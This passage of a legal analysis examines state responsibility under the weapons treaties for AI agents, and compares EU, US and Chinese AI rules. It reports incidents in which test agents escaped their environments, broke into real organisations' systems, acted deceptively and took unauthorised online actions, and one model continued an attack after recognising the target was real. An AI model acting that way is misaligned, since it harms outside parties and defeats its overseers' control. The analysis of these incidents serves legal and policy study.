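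Under Article 5, the acts of a body outside the government count as acts of the state if the law empowers that body to exercise governmental authority and it is using that authority at the time. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company polices its trains, but not for how it sells tickets. Private firms that guard prisoners and airlines that carry out immigration or quarantine checks can also fall under this article.

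Article 8 applies to people who have no official position but act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that another state complains of. Most disputes about private groups depend on how much control is needed.

A state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards, under Article 11, if it "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own. Iran did this when its leaders decided to keep the American embassy occupied and its staff hostage. Approval alone is not enough. In 2005 Serbia's government issued a declaration after television showed a paramilitary unit murdering prisoners near Srebrenica, and Bosnia argued that Serbia had thereby accepted responsibility for genocide. The International Court of Justice held that the declaration was political and not an admission.

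State A's government would not adopt a break-in at a foreign laboratory merely by praising the company whose agent did it, but it would if it announced that the operation had served national policy and ordered the company to continue. If State A's officials took over a banned toxin that an agent had obtained and kept it as a weapon, their own decision would breach the treaty, so State B would hardly need to rely on Article 11.

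### Effective control and overall control

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's argument that everything the contras did was therefore attributable to the United States. It found no clear evidence that the United States controlled the contras so completely, "in all fields", that they should count as acting on its behalf. Without such control, Nicaragua had to show that the United States had effective control of the specific operations in which the contras committed abuses. The contras' heavy dependence on American support did not prove this. The United States was still responsible for its own support for them.

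The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in 1999. In the trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, it had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict. Its Appeals Chamber held that Yugoslavia needed only "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces for the conflict to count as international. That required Yugoslavia to pay for and equip the forces and to take part in planning and supervising their military operations, but not to direct each operation.

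The International Court of Justice returned to the question in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. It found that Serbia had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support, and that withdrawing it would have greatly constrained their options. But the Court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, because there was not enough evidence that the killers were acting under Serbian control or direction (Dworkin, 2007, *International Court Rules That Serbia is Not Responsible for Genocide*). The Court also rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility. According to *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, an article in the *European Journal of International Law*, the Court accepted at most that this looser test might help classify an armed conflict.

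A court would therefore most likely apply the effective control test to a company that runs AI agents. The main objection to this test is that a government can escape responsibility by supporting a group generously and leaving the details to others. AI agents strengthen this objection, because a government could have a contractor give an agent a broad goal and let the agent choose the means. The overall control test, however, could make a state answer for acts that it neither ordered nor knew about. Adopting it would probably change little for AI developers, since the tribunal in *Tadić* designed this looser test for groups organised like armies and required specific instructions for other private persons.

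Proof may be a bigger obstacle than the choice of test. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as grave as genocide, including on attribution, and it could well demand the same of a state that accuses another of making biological weapons. State B would also have to prove who was running the agent. Two of the three organisations affected by Anthropic's agents had noticed nothing until the company contacted them, and the company had not yet reached the third when it made its disclosure.

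### An ordinary commercial developer

Anthropic describes no government role in its three incidents. The agents were working for the company in tests that involved an outside partner, Irregular. On those facts, no government gave instructions or controlled the operation, and neither firm was exercising public powers. The break-ins were therefore private acts, and the United States would not be responsible for them merely because Anthropic is an American company.

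The answer would be the same if the company had needed a government licence. Article 5 applies to companies that exercise the state's authority, and the International Law Commission stresses that a law permitting an activity as part of general regulation is not enough. A licence to release a model lets a company do its own business. Granting the licence is an act of the state, so if State A's regulator approved a model without reading the test results, State B could complain about the approval, but the company's later conduct would still be private.

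Public funding also does not, by itself, make a company's conduct attributable to the state. Heavy subsidies and military aid did not make the United States responsible for everything the contras did, so a research grant or discounted access to a government supercomputer will not make State A responsible for everything an AI developer does. But the funding may itself be unlawful. If officials knowingly funded a chemical weapons project, State A would breach the CWC's ban on assistance, even if the project remained entirely private.

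State A may also host the company's offices and data centres, which gives it the power to regulate them. That power matters a great deal for prevention, but attribution under Article 8 depends on whether the state actually directed or controlled the conduct.

Even state ownership of a company is usually not enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state. After the Iranian revolution, a state-owned oil company seized property belonging to an American firm. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct it. The tribunal held Iran responsible in other cases where there was evidence that the state had used its control of a company to achieve a particular result. If State A owned shares in an AI developer, attribution would depend mainly on whether it had used them to bring about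 the conduct in question.

### A developer under a government contract

A contract alone is weak evidence that a state is responsible for a company's conduct, because governments buy AI services for many ordinary purposes. If a health ministry pays for a chatbot that answers patients' questions, the developer does not become a state body, and the state is not responsible for the developer's other business. But if the law let a company's agents inspect imports of biological material and detain suspicious shipments, the company would be exercising public powers. The state would be responsible under Article 5 for how the company used those powers, even if the company exceeded its authority.

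The simplest case under Article 8 is a contract that orders the unlawful act. If State A's defence ministry told a developer to have its agents design and obtain a toxin weapon, the work would be attributable to State A, even though the developer is private and software carried out most of the steps.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the instructions are lawful and the agent does something else. Suppose the ministry hires a developer to test the security of the ministry's own laboratories, and the developer's agent breaks into a laboratory in State B. According to the International Law Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. A court would ask whether the break-in was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

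The terms of the assignment could then be crucial. If the contract listed the permitted targets, an attack on a foreign laboratory was probably outside the mission. If it required the developer to find a way in by any route, the break-in looks more like part of the job. In its tests, Anthropic had not told its agents where they could and could not look, and it now thinks clear limits would probably have kept them off the internet. A government that gives a contractor's agents an open-ended task would find it harder to deny responsibility for the result.

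The ministry's position would also be weaker if its own officials ran the test, for example by choosing the targets, watching the agent work and deciding when to stop it. State A would then have effective control of the operation, and the break-in would be attributable to it even if the agent had ignored a particular instruction. The agent's unpredictability would be a weak defence, because control of an operation has never required a commander to predict everything that each soldier will do. State A would have a stronger defence if the agent had escaped from the operation altogether and nobody could stop it, since Article 8 does not cover conduct that has escaped the state's control.

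### A state agency running a private model

In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models behaved deceptively and engaged in harmful activity, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents also took unauthorised actions online. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.

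OpenAI's own tests were private conduct, like Anthropic's, but the institute's tests were acts of the United Kingdom under Article 4 because an organ of the state ran them. This attribution holds even though private companies in another country built the models.

That does not mean the United Kingdom broke international law. Attribution establishes only whose conduct it was, and an unauthorised action online is wrongful between states only if it breaches an obligation that one state owes another. Likewise, if a government laboratory's agent ordered a toxin, State B would have to show that the order breached the BWC or the CWC. It might not have done so if, for example, the laboratory needed the toxin for a vaccine.

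The companies' home country would not share responsibility just because the companies supplied the models. Article 6 covers organs that one state lends to another, such as a medical unit sent to help in an epidemic, but it does not cover private companies that were never organs of their home state. The United States would therefore not be responsible under that rule for what a British agency did with an American model.

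### An agent that acts against instructions

Anthropic's agents may not have disobeyed anyone. The company had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but this was untrue because of a mistake. It found no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own, and concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. However, one older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret these events, and was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

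OpenAI's models came closer to disobedience, because Anthropic's summary describes them as breaking out of an isolated environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own. SecurityWeek reports that the model tried to abandon its task, but a flaw in the test prevented it, and the model then entered an outside system. It would be odd to call that disobedience. Before deciding that an agent acted against instructions, a court would need to know what the instructions were and what the agent could do to comply with them.

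A state agency might, however, clearly forbid its AI agent to contact foreign suppliers, and the agent might order a banned toxin from one anyway. One view is that the agent is only a tool. The Articles on State Responsibility attribute to states the conduct of persons and entities, which here means human beings and bodies such as companies or government departments. Software is neither, so the relevant conduct is the agency's decision to deploy the agent and leave it running. The order is a consequence of that decision, much as a crash is a consequence of launching a faulty drone.

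The opposing view is that the AI's autonomy leaves a gap in state responsibility. Nobody at the agency decided to order the toxin, and the officials had expressly forbidden it. The developers may have been unable to predict the order or explain it afterwards. On this view, if state responsibility depends on human conduct, there may be no human act that matches the one the treaty forbids.

The tool view is more convincing on attribution. International law already makes states responsible for officials who disobey. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means that came with it. Article 7 states the general rule that a state is responsible for its organs and others who exercise governmental authority, even when they ignore instructions.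 It would be strange if a state remained responsible for a disobedient officer but not for a disobedient program. A court that preferred to treat the agent like an official would reach the same result under Article 7.

Anthropic's break-ins were not attributable to the United States because the conduct of private parties is not ordinarily attributable to a state. The agents' autonomy was not the reason here either, since the result would have been the same if the company's human employees had carried out the break-ins during a private test.

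### Intention and causation

Autonomy could still matter after attribution, when a court decides whether the state's conduct breached an obligation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) considers what happens when a state deploys an AI system that causes unintended harm. The article covers only the use of force under the UN Charter, so it does not settle what the weapons treaties require, but it shows why attributing conduct to a state may not be enough to establish a breach.

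Most writers on the use of force think a state breaches the ban only if it intended to use force. Buchan argues instead that responsibility should be objective, meaning it does not depend on intention or negligence. Otherwise a state might escape responsibility if, for example, an AI system meant to defend its own networks malfunctioned and attacked another country's. The victim would also have to prove what a government had intended, which is rarely easy.

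Buchan relies partly on the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The pilots had used an outdated map, but China insisted that NATO was responsible "whether deliberate or not". This evidence is inconclusive because, as Buchan acknowledges, China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. More recent statements about cyber operations support the argument better. Australia and New Zealand, for example, would consider effects that a state intended or could reasonably have expected.

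Buchan would limit objective responsibility through the separate requirement of causation, so that a state does not answer for everything that follows from deploying an AI system. After attributing the conduct to the state, a court would consider how directly that conduct led to the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable. The connection would be much closer if a state agency's AI agent released a toxin itself than if it published a chemistry paper that a stranger later misused.

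The International Law Commission has no general rule on whether a breach requires fault. That depends on the obligation, so the wording of the weapons treaties matters more than the law on force. If a government laboratory's agent built up a large stock of toxin with no peaceful use, State B could argue that this breached the BWC, whatever the officials intended.

The CWC's definition of a chemical weapon refers to intention, but this may not help the state. To rely on the exception for permitted purposes, a government would have to identify such a purpose, and it could not easily do so by showing that nobody had intended to have the chemical. The government might answer that "develop" and "produce" imply a human decision, or that its laboratory's work as a whole was peaceful. No court appears to have considered the point. Either defence would become much weaker once officials discovered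 the chemical and chose to keep it without a lawful purpose.

### The duty to prevent when attribution fails

If State B cannot attribute an agent's act to State A, it can still argue that State A failed in its duty to prevent the act, as Bosnia successfully argued against Serbia. The International Law Commission's description of this kind of responsibility refers to a failure to take "necessary measures", a phrase also used in both weapons treaties.

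The two claims depend on different facts, so a claim that State A failed in its duty of prevention could succeed without evidence that it instructed, directed or controlled the developer. The standard of proof for prevention may also be slightly lower. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice required fully conclusive evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, but "a high level of certainty" that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide.

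A government could require developers to check all routes to the internet before tests and monitor the logs during them. Anthropic says in its disclosure that these precautions would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Neither would stop useful research. A duty to report escapes would also help, since the affected organisations may not notice them.

After the disclosures of summer 2026, governments can hardly claim they did not know that AI agents could escape test environments. But a government that knows an AI agent can break into a company's computers does not necessarily know that it could obtain a pathogen or a nerve agent. The disclosures are therefore better evidence that states should require secure testing of AI agents with dangerous biological or chemical abilities than that they should forbid companies to build them.

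## AI laws in the European Union, the United States and China measured against the treaty duties

A law can help a state meet its duties under the BWC and the CWC without mentioning either treaty. A statute on product safety or online services, like one on weapons, may help prevent people from making biological weapons.

How the laws of the European Union, the United States and China compare with the treaty duties depends heavily on whether "necessary measures" means only criminal law and its enforcement (the narrow reading) or also rules for people with no hostile purpose (the broad reading). These are the main rules that matter for AI developers at the end of 2026:

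| Law | What it requires | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal weapons crimes | Do not make or hold biological or chemical weapons, or knowingly help others to do so | Federal investigators and prosecutors | Life in prison, or death if a chemical weapon kills someone |
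| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents | State emergency office and attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar to California's law | State financial regulator and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's generative AI measures | Keep illegal content out of public services, pass a security assessment in some cases | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
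| China's biosecurity and criminal laws | Do not make biological weapons or help others to do so | Police and prosecutors | Death, in the most serious cases involving dangerous pathogens |

### The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The EU is not a party to either treaty, but all 27 of its member states are, and they ban work on biological and chemical weapons through their own criminal laws. The AI Act applies directly in every member state and adds duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

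*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents to the AI Office and to protect the model against cyberattack. The article does not mention weapons, but *Recital 110* in the Act's preamble includes chemical and biological risks among those that need attention, especially the ways a model could make weapons easier to develop. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not impose duties. This one attributes the concern to "international approaches" and does not cite the BWC or the CWC, so it is poor evidence that the EU thought the treaties required the Act.

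The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires any company that signs to always consider whether its model could enable a chemical or biological attack. The company must define measurable levels of risk, test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and allow a margin for error. It may proceed with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must send the AI Office a report justifying this finding before the model goes on the market. Outside experts must usually test the model too, with exceptions for models similar to ones already assessed as safe.

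Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. But a company that does not sign must still satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so. This binding duty makes the EU's system much stronger than a set of company promises. Its main weakness is that each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge those criteria, but neither the Act nor the code sets a level of biological or chemical capability at which a company must not release a model.

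The Act also leaves out some products that matter for the weapons treaties. A model counts as general-purpose only if it can do a wide range of tasks, so a tool that only designs proteins or plans chemical syntheses probably falls outside these duties, however dangerous it is. The OPCW's scientific advisers were worried about such tools. The Act is also limited geographically, because Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level". If State A were an EU member and State B were in Africa, protecting State B would not be a direct aim of the Act. It might still protect State B in practice, since a company that makes its model safer for Europeans will probably sell the same model elsewhere.

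### The Commission's powers and the planned investigations

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from providers and evaluate their models itself. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also accept a provider's commitments and make them legally binding. The Commission can use these powers before an attack occurs, so they fit the word "prevent" in Article IV of the BWC well.

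*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine companies that intentionally or negligently break the rules, give misleading information or ignore a request to take measures. The company has a right to a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. These administrative fines may count as penalties under Article VII of the CWC, but the AI Act alone would not satisfy that article because it does not prohibit people from making chemical weapons.

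The first test of these powers concerns the AI agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had sent requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered, among other subjects, whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

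On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No breach has been found so far. The incidents involved hacking, not weapons, but a company that cannot contain an agent during a hacking test might also fail to contain one with dangerous biological abilities.

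The early record of enforcement, which matters for due diligence, is mixed. The Commission demanded information within three months of gaining its powers. But according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software library service. Staffing may also be a problem. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs more resources and political support.

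### The exemption for research and testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the EU AI Act does not apply to their tests. Article 2 excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. The preamble explains that lawmakers wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

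The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents reached real companies' systems, but a model that leaves a simulation by accident does not fit that definition well. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market, so applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation.

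The European Commission takes a wider view, and told Soares that providers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this because it covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that a model can also count as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise argues that companies cannot assume their in-house models are exempt.

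The Commission's position is strongest for a model that later goes on sale or that employees already use to build the company's products, and weakest for a purely experimental model that never leaves the laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in may be close to the weakest case, since OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report that incident but may not require companies to report similar ones in future.

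Whether a model is on the market makes no difference under the weapons treaties. A thief or a disloyal employee could use an unreleased model to help make a toxin, and such a model may have fewer safeguards than the public version. If the exemption covers unreleased models, EU law has a gap under the broad reading of Article IV. A member state could not use either the exemption or its own statutes as a defence. It might be able to fill the gap, since the AI Act leaves national security to the member states.

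### Federal crimes and state laws in the United States

The United States easily meets the narrow reading of the treaty duties. Under section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code, which comes from a 1989 act implementing the BWC, anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or keeps a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison. So does anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation do so. Section 229, which Congress passed in 1998 to implement the CWC, makes it a crime to "assist or induce, in any way, any person" to make or use a chemical weapon. Both laws also apply to Americans abroad.

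Another federal law, section 842(p), makes it a crime to distribute information on making a weapon of mass destruction if the distributor intends it to help someone commit a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans one. An AI company could therefore face prosecution if it kept serving a customer it knew was making nerve agent. But all these offences depend on what the accused knew or intended, so a company whose model unknowingly helps someone make a weapon commits none of them. Nor do they require companies to check their models for dangerous abilities before release.

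Congress does not appear to have created such a duty elsewhere. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results, but that requirement lapsed with the order in January 2025. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers. The tests give officials some knowledge of the risks, which matters for due diligence, but no developer has to take part.

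California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Under the law, these risks include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Before releasing a model, large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

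New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties in 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have come much closer than the final law to the preventive duty that the broad reading requires. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature then agreed to replace much of the text, including the ban, with wording close to California's.

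The federal government has opposed many of these state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft federal legislation that would override state laws conflicting with national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress sets it aside. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the federal government also opposes international regulation of AI because it fears the effect on innovation.

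### Why a federal structure does not excuse a breach

If American rules fell short of Article IV, the division of powers between the federal government and the states would not be a valid excuse. A treaty normally binds a country for its whole territory, and neither weapons treaty makes an exception for federal countries. A federal country is also responsible for what its states do.

The International Court of Justice applied this rule to Arizona in the *LaGrand* case. Arizona had sentenced a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, to death without telling him of his right to help from the German consulate. In March 1999 the Court ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution while the judges considered the case, and added that the governor of Arizona had to respect the country's international commitments. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day. In 2001 the Court held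 that the United States had breached the order.

American courts may still give federalism more weight. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used section 229 against a woman who put irritant chemicals on the door and letterbox of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn. The Supreme Court interpreted the statute narrowly because it did not believe that Congress had meant to take over the prosecution of local assaults. A serious plot to make nerve agent would be a very different case. But if a court narrowed the law to exclude conduct the CWC requires states to punish, the United States would be responsible for the gap.

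Federalism can also help a government meet its treaty duties, since SB 53 counts as a US measure even though Congress had no part in it. The federal government would therefore weaken its position if it had the law struck down without replacing it. The treaties do not forbid a country to replace one measure with another, but the federal government would find it hard to present the lack of rules as an oversight after going to court to remove them.

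### China's rules and planned legislation

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, is closer to the treaties' wording than any of the AI laws. Article 61 commits the state to take "all necessary measures" against the threat of biological weapons. It bans making, acquiring and keeping them, and forbids helping others to do so by any means. The criminal law punishes the illegal production, trade and storage of toxic substances and infectious pathogens. On paper, China therefore also satisfies the narrow reading, at least for biological weapons. The ban on assistance could apply to an AI developer, although it does not specify what the developer would have to know.

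China's main binding rules for AI developers are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Providers must not generate content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Officials can order a company to correct a fault or suspend its service.

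These powers are considerable, but their main purpose is to control the content a service provides to the public. A chatbot that gives instructions for making sarin would presumably breach the ban on dangerous content. The measures do not specifically require developers to find out whether a model could help a skilled user plan a synthesis or modify a virus. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, but it is non-binding guidance.

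The measures also apply only to services offered to the public in China, and they expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to that public. Some leading Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download, and a user abroad who runs one on a private computer is outside this system. If China were State A and the private group in State B had downloaded a Chinese model, China could point to few binding rules that addressed the model's release.

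In November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported. Article IV requires states to take measures, and a plan to legislate is not one. The announcement could still matter for due diligence, since it shows that the government knows existing rules may be inadequate. If years passed without a law, other states could cite the announcement against China.

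### Whether publishing a risk framework is enough

In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, Sofi (2026) argues that existing laws require little more than published frameworks and that, because of the danger, companies should have to disclose their weapons-related tests to an outside body with real authority. Sofi also claims that none of the laws specifically addresses those tests. This criticism is too harsh on the EU, because the code of practice requires testing for chemical and biological risks and a report to the AI Office. It is fairer for California, whose law covers weapons risks but mostly leaves the choice of tests to the company.

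Requiring companies to publish their precautions may lead them to take more, and it lets outside researchers compare what companies say with what they do. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework. California also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, which may alert it to some dangers before release.

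But a company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it faithfully. The law sets no maximum level of risk, and it does not let officials stop a release because they find the company's precautions inadequate. If State A had a law like SB 53, it could show that it had required the company to consider the danger, but not that any official had judged whether the company's precautions were adequate.

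On the narrow reading, a published framework is more than the BWC requires, provided the state also has suitable criminal laws. On the broad reading, it is probably not enough for a country with the most capable developers, unless officials examine the underlying evidence and can act on it. A small country with no such developers might reasonably require only a published framework. Even for the United States, a finding of breach would be far from certain, because a court might excuse anything short of a manifest failure.

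The EU comes closest to satisfying the broad reading because an official body sees the risk assessment and can order changes. It could still share more of what it learns. The chairs of the code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to use the information from companies in its work with other governments, while protecting trade secrets. Confidential treatment is reasonable, but the OPCW and the governments most at risk would gain little from reports that the EU did not share with them.

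### Voluntary company policies as a substitute for law

A government that relies on developers' safety policies instead of law is relying on commitments that developers can withdraw. One of the best-known policies is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks as its models improve. According to Sofi, earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate before a model reached a dangerous level of ability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with public goals that it described as non-binding.

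The new version was only partly a retreat, because it also added regular risk reports, outside review in high-risk cases and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic said the world would not be safer if it stopped while competitors carried on. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, replied that by this logic Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

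A state that had relied on the old policy would have lost its main protection against a dangerous release because a company reconsidered its commercial position, without any decision by the government. The state's own duty would have stayed the same, because a private company cannot reduce it by changing its policy.

A law based on company frameworks does not fully solve this problem. Under SB 53, a large developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop a promise to pause and still comply with the law. The EU code gives companies less freedom, since a signatory must keep its framework up to date with the state of the art and may not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

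Voluntary policies still have some legal value. The BWC's parties have endorsed codes of conduct for scientists, and a state that knows a company tests its models thoroughly may have less reason to impose its own tests. But to rely on such a policy, the state should at least know what the company does, verify this, and have the power to intervene if the company stops. Under the CWC, a voluntary policy could never replace the required ban on assisting with chemical weapons, because Article VII calls for penal legislation.

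### The objections to stricter rules

The strongest defence for a government with light rules is that the treaties let states choose their own means. The United States could argue that its criminal laws on weapons, laboratory controls, DNA screening policies and voluntary model testing make a licensing system for AI unnecessary. A court should take this argument seriously, since neither treaty prescribes licensing or any other form of regulation. But that freedom assumes that the chosen measures can prevent the danger, and little on the American list would bind a developer whose own tests showed that its model gave substantial help with a pathogen.

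Free expression is a more serious objection in the United States than in Europe or China. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, although it accepted that national security could justify some restrictions. A developer might claim the same protection for a published model, but it is uncertain whether the comparison with source code holds, because a model's files are mostly numbers that people cannot read. Disclosure rules may also be challenged. In 2024 another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The court found that these parts probably compelled the companies to speak on controversial subjects.

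The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the United States, protects free expression but allows restrictions that are provided by law and necessary for national security or public health. A requirement to report confidentially to a regulator on a model's ability to help with nerve agents would easily meet that test. A general ban on publishing models would be much harder to justify, because it would also cover models that pose no such danger.

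Supporters of the AI Act dispute that regulation conflicts with innovation, and Uuk reports Virkkunen's argument that well-designed rules build the trust innovation depends on. That may be true of consumer products, but it is less convincing for a small research group that has to pay for expensive tests. The EU code partly addresses this by letting smaller companies comply in simpler ways and by encouraging methods that reduce biosecurity risks without removing useful biomedical abilities. A government that took a similar approach could more easily show that its rules respect Article X of the BWC, which protects the peaceful exchange of biological science.

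Competition between countries raises a harder version of the same objection, since a government may fear that if it alone restrains its developers, the work will move abroad and the danger will remain. Anthropic made a similar argument about competing companies. This concern is a good reason for governments to agree on common rules, but it is a weak legal defence, because the court in the Bosnian Genocide case did not let a state excuse its inaction by claiming that its efforts would have failed.

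Finally, a government could object that nobody has shown how much AI models increase the chance of an attack. The EU code applies the precautionary principle, so companies must consider how a model's abilities are likely to develop even if the evidence is incomplete. Critics can fairly reply that precaution has no obvious limit and could justify almost any restriction. A government can make that argument more credibly if it has looked for the evidence. If officials tested successive models and found that they added little to what textbooks and ordinary laboratory training already provide, lighter rules could be all that Article IV requires.

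## The Biological Weapons Convention Working Group's draft on emerging technologies

The AI laws of the European Union, the United States and China differ too much to show that governments agree on what Article IV of the BWC requires. The treaty's parties could help clarify this by adopting a common text, and a working group open to all of them has been negotiating one since 2023. Its draft of October 2025 applies the language of Article IV to emerging technologies, but the sections on technology and national measures do not mention AI. The parties had adopted nothing when the group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026.

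### The mandate and the consensus rule

The parties created the Working Group at their Ninth Review Conference in December 2022. Its mandate, reproduced in the draft, requires it to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" and recommend them to the parties. Its seven topics include scientific and technological developments, verification, and national implementation (the laws and other measures each state adopts at home). The measures must also support research and economic development, "avoiding any negative impacts". Taken literally, that phrase would rule out almost any duty on AI developers, since even a light testing requirement costs companies money. The parties can hardly have meant this, but a government reluctant to accept such duties could easily cite the phrase to object to them.

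The group works by consensus, so a single state can block its report. An adopted report goes to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, or to an earlier special conference, which decides on any further action. Review Conferences also adopt their understandings by consensus, so an opponent could also block the text there.

The parties had hoped that the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it missed that date. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, writes in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that about half of the draft was agreed when the December 2025 session closed. The share was about 75% at the end of the February 2026 session, including text that delegates had accepted only informally (Guthrie, 2026, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*). Text agreed in formal meetings alone reached 90.6% on 18 August (Guthrie, 2026, *The Ninth Session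 of the BWC Working Group*). With informally accepted text included, the share was 93.5% after the August session. These percentages measure the amount of text, not its importance. In February the group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, warned that what was left "may be the most difficult parts".

The last session was due to end on 11 December 2026, and no outcome is on record. António Guterres told the session's opening meeting that the treaty has no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. The draft would create the body and the mechanism, but for verification it would only set up another working group.

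### Paragraph 13 and the section on national measures

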